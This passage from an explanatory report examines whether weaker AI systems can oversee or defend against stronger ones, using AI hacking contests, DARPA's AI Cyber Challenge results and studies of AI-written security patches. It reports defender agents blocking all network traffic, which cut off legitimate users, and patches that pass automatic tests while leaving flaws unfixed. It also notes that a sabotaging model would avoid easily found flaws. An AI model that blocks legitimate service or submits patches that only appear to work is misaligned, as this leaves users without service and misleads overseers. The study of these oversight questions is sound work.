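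### Mayhem against people

The clearest case of a weaker machine facing stronger opponents came straight after the final. DEF CON, the hacking conference held alongside it, invited Mayhem to compete in its own tournament for about 48 hours against 14 human teams. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, said that any finish other than last "would be shocking".

Mayhem finished last, with 72,047 points. The winning team, Plaid Parliament of Pwning, scored 113,555, but the team just above Mayhem beat it by only 1,321 points. Brumley (2018) reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. Brumley led the company that built Mayhem and mentored the winning human team.

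The scores may make the contest look closer than it was. The tournament used the Cyber Grand Challenge's format that year, and if idle programs earned points as they had in DARPA's final, a team could have scored well without achieving much. Even so, Mayhem kept its programs running against better opponents and competed with the weaker teams, though it could not keep up with the best.

Brumley attributes the difference to complementary strengths. In one case the winning team suspected a line of code was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced a working exploit because it could track a combination of program states too complicated for a person to follow. People were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack, whereas Mayhem looked only for the kinds of flaw its makers had programmed it to find.

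The machines also had the advantage of speed. In DARPA's final, some of them found and patched copies of famous flaws in under five minutes, according to Davidson. One of these flaws, Heartbleed, had gone unnoticed in much of the world's server software for nearly two and a half years. A weaker defender can therefore do well when the threat is familiar and being first matters. An older overseer may likewise be quick to catch the mistakes that models of its own time made, but miss those that only newer models make.

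### Contests between language-model agents

By 2025, language models could play both sides of such a contest. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. In each match, two teams received identical Linux computers with security flaws. Each team ran one agent to attack its rival's computer and another to defend its own, and all the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defender started with full control of its computer, while the attacker had only its target's network address. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and the platform deducted points whenever a service stopped working.

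With two teams per match, there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence:

| Result | Number of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke into the rival's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

If patching one flaw counts as success, defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers, a statistically significant difference. If defenders also have to keep their services running, their success rate falls by more than half and the advantage disappears. Defenders often broke their services by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Twelve of the 23 matches ended in a draw. Only three were won by capturing the hidden files that attackers were after, and the other eight went to the team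 that had kept its services running.

Balassone and colleagues take the result as evidence against the view that AI inherently favours attackers, but the data are too limited to settle the question. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between attackers and defenders who kept services running runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The strictest measure of defence also counts cases in which the attacker failed to find a way in. Attackers failed in 33 of 46 attempts, and longer matches might have given them time to succeed. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software.

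*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a later and broader comparison, also found that neither attack nor defense had a general advantage. It tested agents separately at exploiting and repairing flaws, including some that had no public fix. Agents did better at exploiting flaws in some environments and at repairing them in others, and the results also varied with the AI system and the type of flaw.

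The same model played both sides in the 23 matches, so they can't show what happens when one side is weaker. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) set different models against each other in 20-minute matches on ten computers. Alias Robotics' own model, alias1, won on two computers, tied on four and lost on four against OpenAI's GPT-5. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, tied on five and lost on two. Yet alias1 had beaten GPT-5 on two sets of security puzzles, by 67% to 58% on the easier set and 31% to 28% on the harder one. Either puzzle scores are a poor guide to live contests or ten computers are too few to tell. The many ties don't necessarily mean that the models were equally good, because two teams that both achieve nothing also tie.

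### A small model against a strong attacker

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, came closer to testing a real capability gap. They had Claude Opus 4.6 attack whole computer networks defended by either a second copy of Opus 4.6 or a much smaller model, alias2-mini, which is meant for organisations that cannot send sensitive data to an outside company. When the two models attacked eight undefended networks, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 *flags*, hidden files that prove a break-in, and alias2-mini captured none.

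The defenders knew the network's layout and had its administrator passwords, while the attacker had to discover everything for itself. On the two more complex networks, which modelled a company and a pair of organisations in a military scenario, the defenders also had a 30-minute head start. The table shows how far the attacker got. For the two simpler networks, it gives the results with one central defender in charge of every computer.

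| Network | Measure | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | Flags captured | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 computers | Flags captured | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Company | Computers taken over | 11 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Military scenario | Computers taken over | All 15, plus 1 unlisted | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The gap made no difference on the two simpler networks, where both models locked down every computer before the attacker could get established, and alias2-mini was often faster. This suggests that a task with a known, repeatable solution doesn't need the strongest model. The defender's placement mattered more than the choice of model. When only one of the 30 computers had a defender, the attacker captured between 18 and 21 flags, about as many as with no defender.

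But both defenders earned their perfect scores on the 30-computer network by setting the firewalls to refuse all connections, which made every server unreachable to legitimate users as well as attackers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not count this loss of service in the scores. Under the Cyber Grand Challenge's rules, those servers would have had an availability of zero and scored nothing.

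alias2-mini's result of zero in the military scenario also overstates how well it defended. It put its firewall rules on its own computer, where they protected nothing else, and it watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, already in place, stopped the attacker. Opus 4.6, by contrast, detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. Both defenders were helped by the short runs, which lasted seven hours or less. Without a defender, the attacker had needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over everything.

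The company network had few protections of its own, so more depended on the defender. Using alias2-mini made no difference to how many computers the attacker took over there. It noticed suspicious connections in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, and it removed malicious software from an earlier break-in, which Opus 4.6 left in place. But it changed none of the passwords the attacker was using, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own computer. Opus 4.6 did change passwords, and the attack took 12 hours instead of four. However, it left factory-set passwords on the monitoring system, and the attacker used them to take control of the network. A defender that is good at detecting attacks can therefore still fail if neither it nor a person responds well.

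Each result with a defender on the company and military networks comes from a single run, and runs vary. In one of two runs on the undefended company network, the attacker took over only 6 of the 13 computers, partly because several crashed. It took over the same number when Opus 4.6 was defending, so Opus 4.6's apparent success in saving computers could be chance, though the long delay is harder to attribute to chance.

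Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think alias2-mini failed on the company network mainly because its instructions had been written for Opus 4.6, and a small model needs more explicit instructions. That may be right, but they did not test it. The small model was not always cheaper. Defending the six-computer network centrally cost $6.41 with alias2-mini and $2.81 with Opus 4.6.

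## The AI Cyber Challenge and its results

Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge searched widely used programs for flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired as many as they could. Unlike in the Cyber Grand Challenge, they faced no attacker. A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven, and each finalist received $2 million to improve its system over the following year. The scored final began on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. DARPA cut off the teams' access to their own systems at the start, so nobody could step in when something broke.

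### What the systems had to do

The final had 48 scored tasks based on 24 open-source projects in C and Java. The projects included curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), each system received the program's source code, tools for building and running it, and a deadline, which in the final was six or twelve hours. Each task also came with one or more *harnesses*, small programs that feed input to part of the software. A flaw counted only if some input to a harness could make the software crash or hang.

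In 16 of the tasks, a flaw could be anywhere in the program. In the other 32, the system also received a change to the program and had to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. These 32 tasks resemble what last year's model does for the payment company. The changes with planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long. Some tasks contained no planted flaw.

A system could earn points in four ways:

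| Submission | What it had to do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | Trigger a flaw reliably | 2, falling to 1 |
| Patch | Remove a flaw and pass the program's tests | 6, falling to 3 |
| Assessment | Judge whether a report of a flaw, supplied by the organisers, was correct | 1, falling to 0.5 |
| Bundle | Match up the proof, patch and report that concern the same flaw | Up to 7, or the same amount deducted for a wrong match |

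The first three lost value steadily, reaching half at the deadline. The organisers then multiplied a system's total for each task by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions on that task that were correct. Suppose a system has twelve hours, proves a flaw after three and patches it after six. The proof earns 1.75 points, the patch earns 4.5, and bundling them adds half their sum, for a total of about 9.4. If half of the system's submissions on the task were wrong, it keeps 94% of that.

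These rules were lenient about false alarms. Even a system that was wrong three times out of four kept 68% of its points. The payment company's engineers would probably abandon an overseer that was wrong this often, because they would have to investigate three harmless changes for every dangerous one.

The planted flaws did not adapt to the systems looking for them. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on old flaws, so that language models could not have learned the answers in training. Rivals could affect each other only through the rule that a patch had to withstand every triggering input that any team or the organisers had produced for that flaw. Trail of Bits designed its system to submit some triggering inputs partly because they might break rivals' patches, according to its *AIxCC finals* (2025). But no system could attack another, or choose a flaw because its rivals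 were likely to miss it.

Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models. No team used up either allowance. According to Carney's slides from the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the teams together spent $359,000 of the $945,000 available.

### Counting the flaws

DARPA first announced that the final contained 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63. The number of flaws that the teams found and patched did not change, but the percentages did:

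| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, first announcement | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

The 68% patch rate in the final is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) presents it as a share of the flaws that teams found. Teams patched 80% of the flaws they found in the final, up from 68% in the semifinal.

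Better language models were only one reason for the improvement. The finalists had another year to work on their systems and far more money to run them. *Two-year Recap* (2025), by a member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, reports that the semifinal budgets were hundreds of times smaller. The semifinal also used a different set of flaws and required a system to prove that a flaw existed before it could score for patching it.

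The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these zero-days, 11 of them patched. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the fullest analysis of the contest, counts 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that outside engineers reproduced 27 candidate issues after the final, but not all of them mattered for security. The developers of Apache POI, which reads office documents, tell users to expect errors of any kind when it processes a file, so they did not treat such errors as security flaws. An overseer can mistake ordinary errors for security flaws if it doesn't know what a program's owners consider dangerous.

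These totals combine the work of seven systems, but a company would probably rely on only one or two overseers, so the next table shows what each system achieved alone. The numbers of proofs and patches include zero-days and are calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues reported.

| Team | Score | Flaws proved | Correct patches | Spent on language models | Total spent |
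|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $12,200 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $2,900 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $1,100 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $600 | $7,800 |

Even the winning system proved the existence of at most 68% of the planted flaws and correctly repaired at most 49%. The seven systems did better together because they missed different flaws, which is a reason to use several dissimilar overseers if a company can afford them.

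DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at about $152, counting any successful proof, patch, assessment or bundle. This understates the cost of the work. At that rate, the total spending of $359,000 would cover about 2,360 successes, but by Zhang and colleagues' figures there were only about 430 correct submissions once duplicates are removed. DARPA's figure probably includes duplicates, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Total spending was about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched, though the teams duplicated much of each other's work. Trail of Bits spent about $2,100 per correct patch, including the cost of finding the flaws.

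The 45-minute average leaves out the flaws that nobody managed to patch, which were presumably the hardest.

### Judging reports of flaws

The assessments were a small part of the contest, but they were the part that most resembled an overseer's job of judging someone else's work. The organisers sent out 13 reports of supposed flaws, eight correct and five incorrect, so a system that accepted every report would have got 8 right. 42-b3yond-6ug's system, which mostly relied on a language model's judgement, got 10 right, and Shellphish's got 9.

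Three teams were more cautious and generally endorsed a report only when their system had a proof that matched it. Fuzzing Brain made no mistakes on the seven reports it judged. Trail of Bits judged only one report and got it right. Team Atlanta judged eight and endorsed two false ones. Thirteen reports are too few to rank the methods, but the results give little sign that the language models of 2025 could reliably tell a real flaw from a plausible description of one without running the program.

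A proof helps because anyone can run it. The drawback of requiring one is that these cautious systems could confirm that a report was right but could not show that it was wrong.

### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability, because Team Atlanta's system kept scoring throughout the final while several others stalled. Many of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, which could have biased their analysis, but they had the organisers' data, and their explanation gives the team less credit for its techniques than it might have claimed.

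Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early but scored little after the third and fourth of the final's seven phases. A Wireshark task in the third phase probably triggered the decline. Building its 47 harnesses took about a terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system that managed its disks badly. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Shellphish had set its language-model budget incorrectly. Some of these explanations are informed guesses because the teams' logs are incomplete.

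The team 42-b3yond-6ug had tried harder than most to avoid such failures. In the semifinal, its system scored nothing on some tasks because it could not build the programs, so the team chose to favour simple, stable methods over new ones. In the final, its system proved 41 flaws, only two fewer than the winner's, but the team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the part that submitted patches.

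Team Atlanta nearly had a similar failure. Its system was meant to avoid patching harnesses, which it recognised by the letters "fuzz" in a file's path. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects, which would have stopped the system from patching anything in them. No project in the final had such a name. The team had divided its system into several independent ones that used different methods and shared little, so that one failure would not stop the rest. Even so, the system failed silently on every task based on Apache POI.

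Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits by 8.7 points because of accuracy penalties. It had allowed its system to submit up to two speculative patches for each one backed by a proof, and the resulting penalty reduced its score by 16.3 points.

The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which team had the most capable defender. It also understates what some of these systems could do in ordinary use, where an engineer could restart a stalled program or clear a full disk. But the payment company would have to notice the stall first, and until it did, the newer model's changes would either pile up or go into use unchecked.

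### What fuzzing could do alone

To separate the difficulty of the flaws from the reliability of the systems, Zhang and colleagues tried standard techniques on every flaw under laboratory conditions. They ran ordinary fuzzing on each vulnerable harness for up to six hours on 16 processor cores, and repeated this three times. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats.

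A minimal patching agent attempted the repairs by searching the code, writing a patch, testing it and trying again. It ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic later used to help test Opus 4. The agent repaired 31 of the 63 flaws for $222 in model fees, and two experts checked its patches by hand. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, repaired 33 for $120. Together, the two agents repaired 36 distinct flaws.

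Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying these techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. This is encouraging for weaker defenders, but the laboratory conditions made the job easier. The fuzzer ran only on harnesses known to contain a flaw, and the patching agents received a working proof and a crash report for each flaw. An overseer reading a new change would have to produce the proof itself, and the patching results do not show that it could.

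The mix of flaws also favoured simple methods, because the organisers made most of the flaws in three of the C projects easy to find. They did this to test how well the systems patched flaws and recognised duplicates. A newer model's mistakes may well resemble the planted flaws, since the organisers based those on mistakes that people had made. But a model that deliberately wrote a dangerous change would have strong reason to avoid flaws that a few hours of fuzzing would expose, so the contest is better evidence about catching mistakes than about catching sabotage.

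The contest systems missed some flaws that fuzzing should have caught, for mundane reasons. One flaw made a program crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but systems that ran it only once detected no crash and discarded a valid proof. Another flaw was visible only with a particular error detector switched on. Several teams had included that detector, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.

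### What fuzzing missed

The contest systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing had missed in the laboratory. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to language models, because these were the teams' main addition to fuzzing. Three of the systems used little besides basic fuzzing and language models, and all three found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed.

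The language models helped most where an input had to meet exact conditions. Some flaws could be reached only through a valid PDF with an embedded form, or through compressed data that passed a mathematical check. Random changes almost never produce such inputs, but a language model can read the code, work out what the program requires and write a short script that generates them.

Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks where the system could see which lines had changed. Two teams built fuzzers that target particular lines, but in these tasks the fuzzers found no flaws that other teams missed. An overseer that reads changes one at a time therefore has an advantage over one that must search a finished program, as long as the danger is in or near the change.

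Seven flaws were found by neither the fuzzer nor any of the contest systems. Two were in curl, and triggering them required several steps of encryption or encoding without a mistake. The language models' errors built up over those steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the models tools to check each step. The other flaws were mainly in PDFBox, a library for handling PDF files. They made the program hang or run out of memory, and the systems had trouble telling one hang from another. A shallow flaw could also keep triggering and stop the fuzzer from reaching deeper ones.

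Repairs were similarly limited. Seven of the Java flaws, four of them infinite loops, were repaired by neither the contest systems nor the two laboratory agents. The patching methods relied heavily on crash reports to locate the fault, and a program that hangs gives much less information about where the fault is than one that crashes.

### Did the best models win?

Trail of Bits avoided the most powerful reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its engineers broke the work into small, well-defined steps and gave them to mid-priced models, which they believed would be good enough. According to Carney's slides, the three models it used most were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Fuzzing Brain, which came fourth, and 42-b3yond-6ug, which came sixth, both had the more powerful Claude Opus 4 among their three most-used models.

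Team Atlanta used reasoning models, but it found that smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini often did better on its tasks than larger ones. It speculated that small models are less likely to overthink a simple repair. It was also the only team to deploy a model it had trained further itself, a version of Meta's openly available Llama that selected relevant code for the patching agents.

This supports the idea that a well-designed system can make up for a weaker model, at least when someone has divided the task into the right pieces. It is weaker evidence about older models, because nearly all of Trail of Bits' spending on language models went to Anthropic, and Sonnet 4 was only about a month old when the final began. The firm chose cheaper models over stronger ones, but the cheaper models were still recent. The minimal patching agent is better evidence for older models because it used Claude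 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, though that model was only one generation behind.

The teams' final ranking almost exactly matched their ranking by spending on language models, with only Theori and Fuzzing Brain out of order. Using language models more may have produced better results, but a system also costs more the longer it keeps running. 42-b3yond-6ug is an exception when teams are compared by the number of flaws they proved. It relied mainly on fuzzing, spent $1,100 on language models and proved nearly as many flaws as Team Atlanta, which spent $29,400. Most of its discovery points came from C programs, where fuzzing works best.

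No team ran the same system with both a stronger and a weaker model, and Zhang and colleagues did not attempt such a comparison afterwards. The contest therefore can't show how many more flaws a stronger model would have found.

### Searching real software

The finalists released their systems as open-source software, but other people struggled to use them. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven depended on contest infrastructure that no longer existed, although some teams later released versions that run on a single computer. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Chin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that system, built a framework for running such systems elsewhere and adapted Team Atlanta's to run on it. The adapted system found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects.

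DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. By the end of this phase in March 2026, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite, and had earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The teams have continued their work since then. Woeste credits Fuzzing Brain with 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta had found 25 in 16 projects, nine of which had been fixed. 42-b3yond-6ug had found 12 in and around the Linux kernel and 10 zero-days in other programs. These counts probably overlap with DARPA's 83, so they can't be added to that total.

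These finds show that the systems can detect more than the kinds of flaw that contest organisers tend to plant. However, the finds are not a clean test of the 2025 versions, because the teams have kept changing their systems. Real flaws differ from planted ones, and maintainers need readable reports, which the contest's scoring software did not require. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system to analyse the software inside medical devices.

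Cybersecurity Dive describes the finalists' systems as far cheaper to run than the strongest new models. Trent Brunson, a research director at Trail of Bits, told the outlet that a company using Claude to look for flaws might spend $50,000 to $75,000 without realising it and get little useful information. Brunson's firm built one of the cheaper systems. The article doesn't report any tests comparing a finalist's system with one of the newer models on the same code.

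## Repairs that pass the tests and are still wrong

After the AI Cyber Challenge's final, people reviewed the patches by hand. The payment company can't do that for hundreds of changes a day, so it would have to let an automatic check approve most repairs. The usual check has three steps:

1. Build the program with the patch included.
2. Run the input that used to trigger the flaw, and confirm that it no longer does.
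3. Run the program's existing tests, and confirm that it still passes them.

*PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch that passes all three steps *plausible*, because it may still be wrong. Other researchers count such a patch as correct. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) counted patches this way when it reported that Claude Code had repaired 16 of 19 Java flaws.

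The invented picture program from the first section shows how a plausible patch can be wrong. The program had room for 1,000 dots but trusted whatever number a file stated, and the file known to crash it stated 5,000. Suppose a model writes this patch:

```
if n is exactly 5,000, refuse the file
```

The program builds, the known file no longer crashes it, and ordinary pictures still open. But a file with the value 5,001 still crashes it. Another patch might reject every file with more than 500 dots in a row. That removes the flaw but also blocks legitimate pictures, and the existing tests won't reveal this if they use only small pictures.

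An automated checker's approval shows only that a patch passed the checker's tests. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports that all 23 of its AI-written patches passed a check that also required the flaw to return when the patch was removed, but it cautions that this does not measure whether the patches are correct in general.

### How many passing patches were wrong

Experts reviewed the two laboratory agents' patches for Zhang and colleagues and rejected many that had passed every automatic check. Claude Code produced passing patches for 53 of the contest's 63 flaws, but 20 of those patches (37.7%) were wrong. The minimal patching agent produced 57, of which 26 (45.6%) were wrong. The minimal agent therefore did better on the automatic checks but repaired slightly fewer flaws correctly, 31 compared with 33. The review took a person-week for each agent, which probably cost far more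 than the model fees.

The more accurate finalists did better in the contest itself. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' patches were wrong. All 11 of Shellphish's were right, but that is a small sample, and the team's strict filtering may have held back patches for harder flaws. Theori and Fuzzing Brain got more than two-thirds of their patches wrong, mostly in bursts on one or two tasks.

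The error rate also depends on how good the tests are. Kim and colleagues, who built Team Atlanta's patching system, sorted its 42 submissions by hand. They found that 1 of 28 patches for planted flaws was wrong, compared with 10 of 14 for flaws that nobody had planted. They attribute the difference to the lack of suitable tests for the unplanted flaws. A company using such a system would mostly repair flaws that nobody had written tests for, so its error rate may be closer to the higher one, although 14 patches is a very small sample.

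### The kinds of error

Many wrong patches stop a crash without fixing the fault that caused it. One of Team Atlanta's contest patches was for a program that crashed while reading saved data. The patch caught the error and returned an empty result, but left the faulty code unchanged.

Other patches fix a fault in only one of the places where it does harm. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in RDKit, a chemistry library, that made a list overflow. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, enlarged that list, but different inputs could still send the same bad values into other lists.

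A patch can also change what the program does or introduce a new fault. In libavif, an image library, one patch stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels used in the colour conversion. A patch for systemd, which runs services on Linux computers, deleted an instruction that released memory, so the program would keep memory it no longer needed.

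Sometimes the agent doesn't know enough about the program. One flaw in Wireshark arose because the code used the length stated in a data packet without checking it, much as the picture program does with the number in a file. Many agents wrote patches that still relied on the stated length.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) sorts 145 wrong patches that newer agents wrote for the contest's flaws into categories, some into more than one. Most often, in 55 cases, the patch changed or broke something the program was supposed to do. In 38 cases it treated the symptom, and in 28 it added a safeguard that was too weak. The existing tests, which are meant to catch broken behaviour, missed it in all 55 cases.

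Agents may treat symptoms so often because a crash report names the code where the program failed, which can be far from the mistake that caused the failure. Shen and colleagues looked at 92 flaws that developers had repaired outside the code named in the report. In 64% of these cases, Codex stopped the crash by changing code that the report did name. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which human developers who knew a program well also often repaired only the symptom.

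### What raises accuracy, and what it costs

Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate finalists tested patches against several triggering inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model review the patch. The researchers did not test these methods separately, so other differences between the teams could explain the differences in accuracy. Fuzzing Brain used all three methods to some extent and had the lowest accuracy of any team, though it used fuzzing and model review only on patches for flaws it had not proved.

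Testing against several inputs that trigger the flaw would quickly expose the patch that refuses only files stating 5,000. Trail of Bits used up to 15 inputs for each error detector, and Shellphish up to 20 for each flaw. Somebody has to find these inputs first, and running them all after every attempt slows the work. Most teams therefore used only a few while writing a patch and the rest just before submitting it. More of these inputs would not expose the patch that rejects legitimate pictures.

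Fuzzing the patched program can find new inputs that trigger the flaw. Shellphish did this for five minutes per patch, which takes little computation but is unlikely to reach a deeply buried flaw. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a more computationally intensive method that runs for up to four rounds. Whenever the system finds a way around the patch, every later version of the patch must block it.

Even extensive testing can miss differences that experts see. Wang and colleagues built a patching agent called Kumushi, which fuzzes each flaw for up to 12 hours before writing a patch, to find different ways to make the program crash. They compared it with Codex by replaying the original input, running the existing tests and replaying further inputs generated by a fuzzer. None of these checks showed a statistically significant difference. Experts then compared the two agents' patches for 144 flaws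 without knowing which agent had written which. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 flaws and Codex's for 39, and judged the other 37 pairs equal. Kumushi's design, including the long fuzzing, seems to have produced better patches.

A second model can also help by choosing between patches. Team Atlanta gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex several patches for the same flaw, all of which had passed the automatic checks, and asked it to pick the best. Overall, it picked at least as many correct patches as the best single agent had produced. Three candidates were usually enough, and adding more did not reliably help. Generating three patches costs about three times as much as generating one, and choosing between them doesn't help if all three are wrong.

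Shen and colleagues tested for changed behaviour more directly, by running the patched program on ordinary inputs and comparing its output with that of a correctly repaired copy. Without this comparison, the agents would have appeared to solve 8 percentage points more tasks. Eighteen of Codex's patches failed only this comparison, and manual review confirmed that all 18 were wrong. But the method needs a correct repair to compare with, which nobody has for a new flaw. The company could compare the patched program with the original instead, but would get a false alarm whenever a good patch changed the output.

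### Have newer models lowered the error rate?

Team Atlanta repeated the laboratory test on the same 63 flaws with ten combinations of agent software and model from early 2026. The best combination correctly repaired about 45 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original test. The share of passing patches that were wrong fell from 38% to about 20%. The weakest combination correctly repaired about 36 flaws, and about 40% of its passing patches were wrong. The model mattered more than the agent software, but each combination ran only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

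Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, compared three generations of Claude on 112 old bugs from 84 projects. They judged each patch by the tests the program's developers added when they fixed the bug. One bug made PHP, a programming language, crash when asked for a range between a number and an empty list. A patch that rejects every mixture of types stops the crash and passes the older tests. But it fails the developers' new test, which checks that PHP still accepts a number together with text such as "0", as it is supposed to.

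The table combines their results with those of Shen and colleagues, who ran older and newer models in the same agent software on 213 tasks. The last column is the share of crash-stopping patches that failed the fuller checks. For the PatchBench models, this share was calculated from the other two columns.

| Study | Model | Stopped the known crash | Passed fuller checks | Crash-stopping patches that failed them |
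|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 44% | 44% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 48% | 43% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 61% | 33% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5 | 96% | 42% | 56% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 58% | 41% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 38% | 56% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 32% | 45% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 44% | 43% |

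Newer models have a lower error rate in every family, but it is still high. The number of wrong patches that get through has fallen more slowly, because newer models also stop more crashes. On the 112 old bugs, a company that approved every patch that stopped the crash would have let through 38 patches from Sonnet 4 that failed the developers' tests, and 33 from the newer Opus 4.7.

The two studies' error rates are not directly comparable. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, which makes their tasks unusually hard. Failing a developer's test also doesn't always mean the program is still vulnerable, as the PHP example shows. But newer models may partly be remembering published fixes to old bugs. On an earlier set of public flaws, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches closely matched the developers' own. For PatchBench, they moved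 the flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code, and such matches almost disappeared.

Giving the agents more help improved their results mainly on the crash test. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4 how to build and test programs in C and C++, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%, but the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 62% of tasks, up only slightly from 59%. On manual review, about 7% of the Codex patches that passed even the fuller checks still left the cause partly unrepaired.

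The software around a model can also become outdated. Shen and colleagues ran the contest's top three systems on GPT-5.6 Sol, with Team Atlanta's also using Opus 4.8. Team Atlanta's system solved 48% of the tasks, Trail of Bits' 43% and Theori's 30%. Codex on GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59% with a quarter of Team Atlanta's budget. Some of Team Atlanta's agents followed fixed procedures, such as changing only one function at a time, which had made up for the weaker planning of 2025 models but hindered the newer ones. If the payment company puts a newer model into an old overseer, it may also have to rebuild the software around the model.

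## What newer models find after older ones have searched

Even a perfect patch protects only against a flaw the defender has found. A weaker defender that relies on finding and fixing flaws can therefore keep out a stronger attacker only if it has fixed the flaws the attacker would use.

The *rediscovery rate* is the share of one searcher's vulnerabilities that another searcher finds independently. Suppose an attacker can find 10 flaws in the payment company's software, and last year's model has already found and fixed 8 of them. The rate is 80%, and the attacker still has 2 flaws to use, which may be enough for an attack.

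An attacker that can find n flaws is left with (1 − r) × n of them, where r is the share the defender has fixed. A stronger attacker finds more flaws, and the extra ones tend to be those a weaker defender misses, so r tends to fall as n rises. If this year's model can find 30 flaws and last year's has fixed 9 of them, 21 remain. Fixing every flaw is hard even for a good defender. If there are 10 flaws and it has an independent 80% chance of fixing each, its chance of fixing them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. It would need about a 93% chance on each flaw to have an even chance of fixing all 10.

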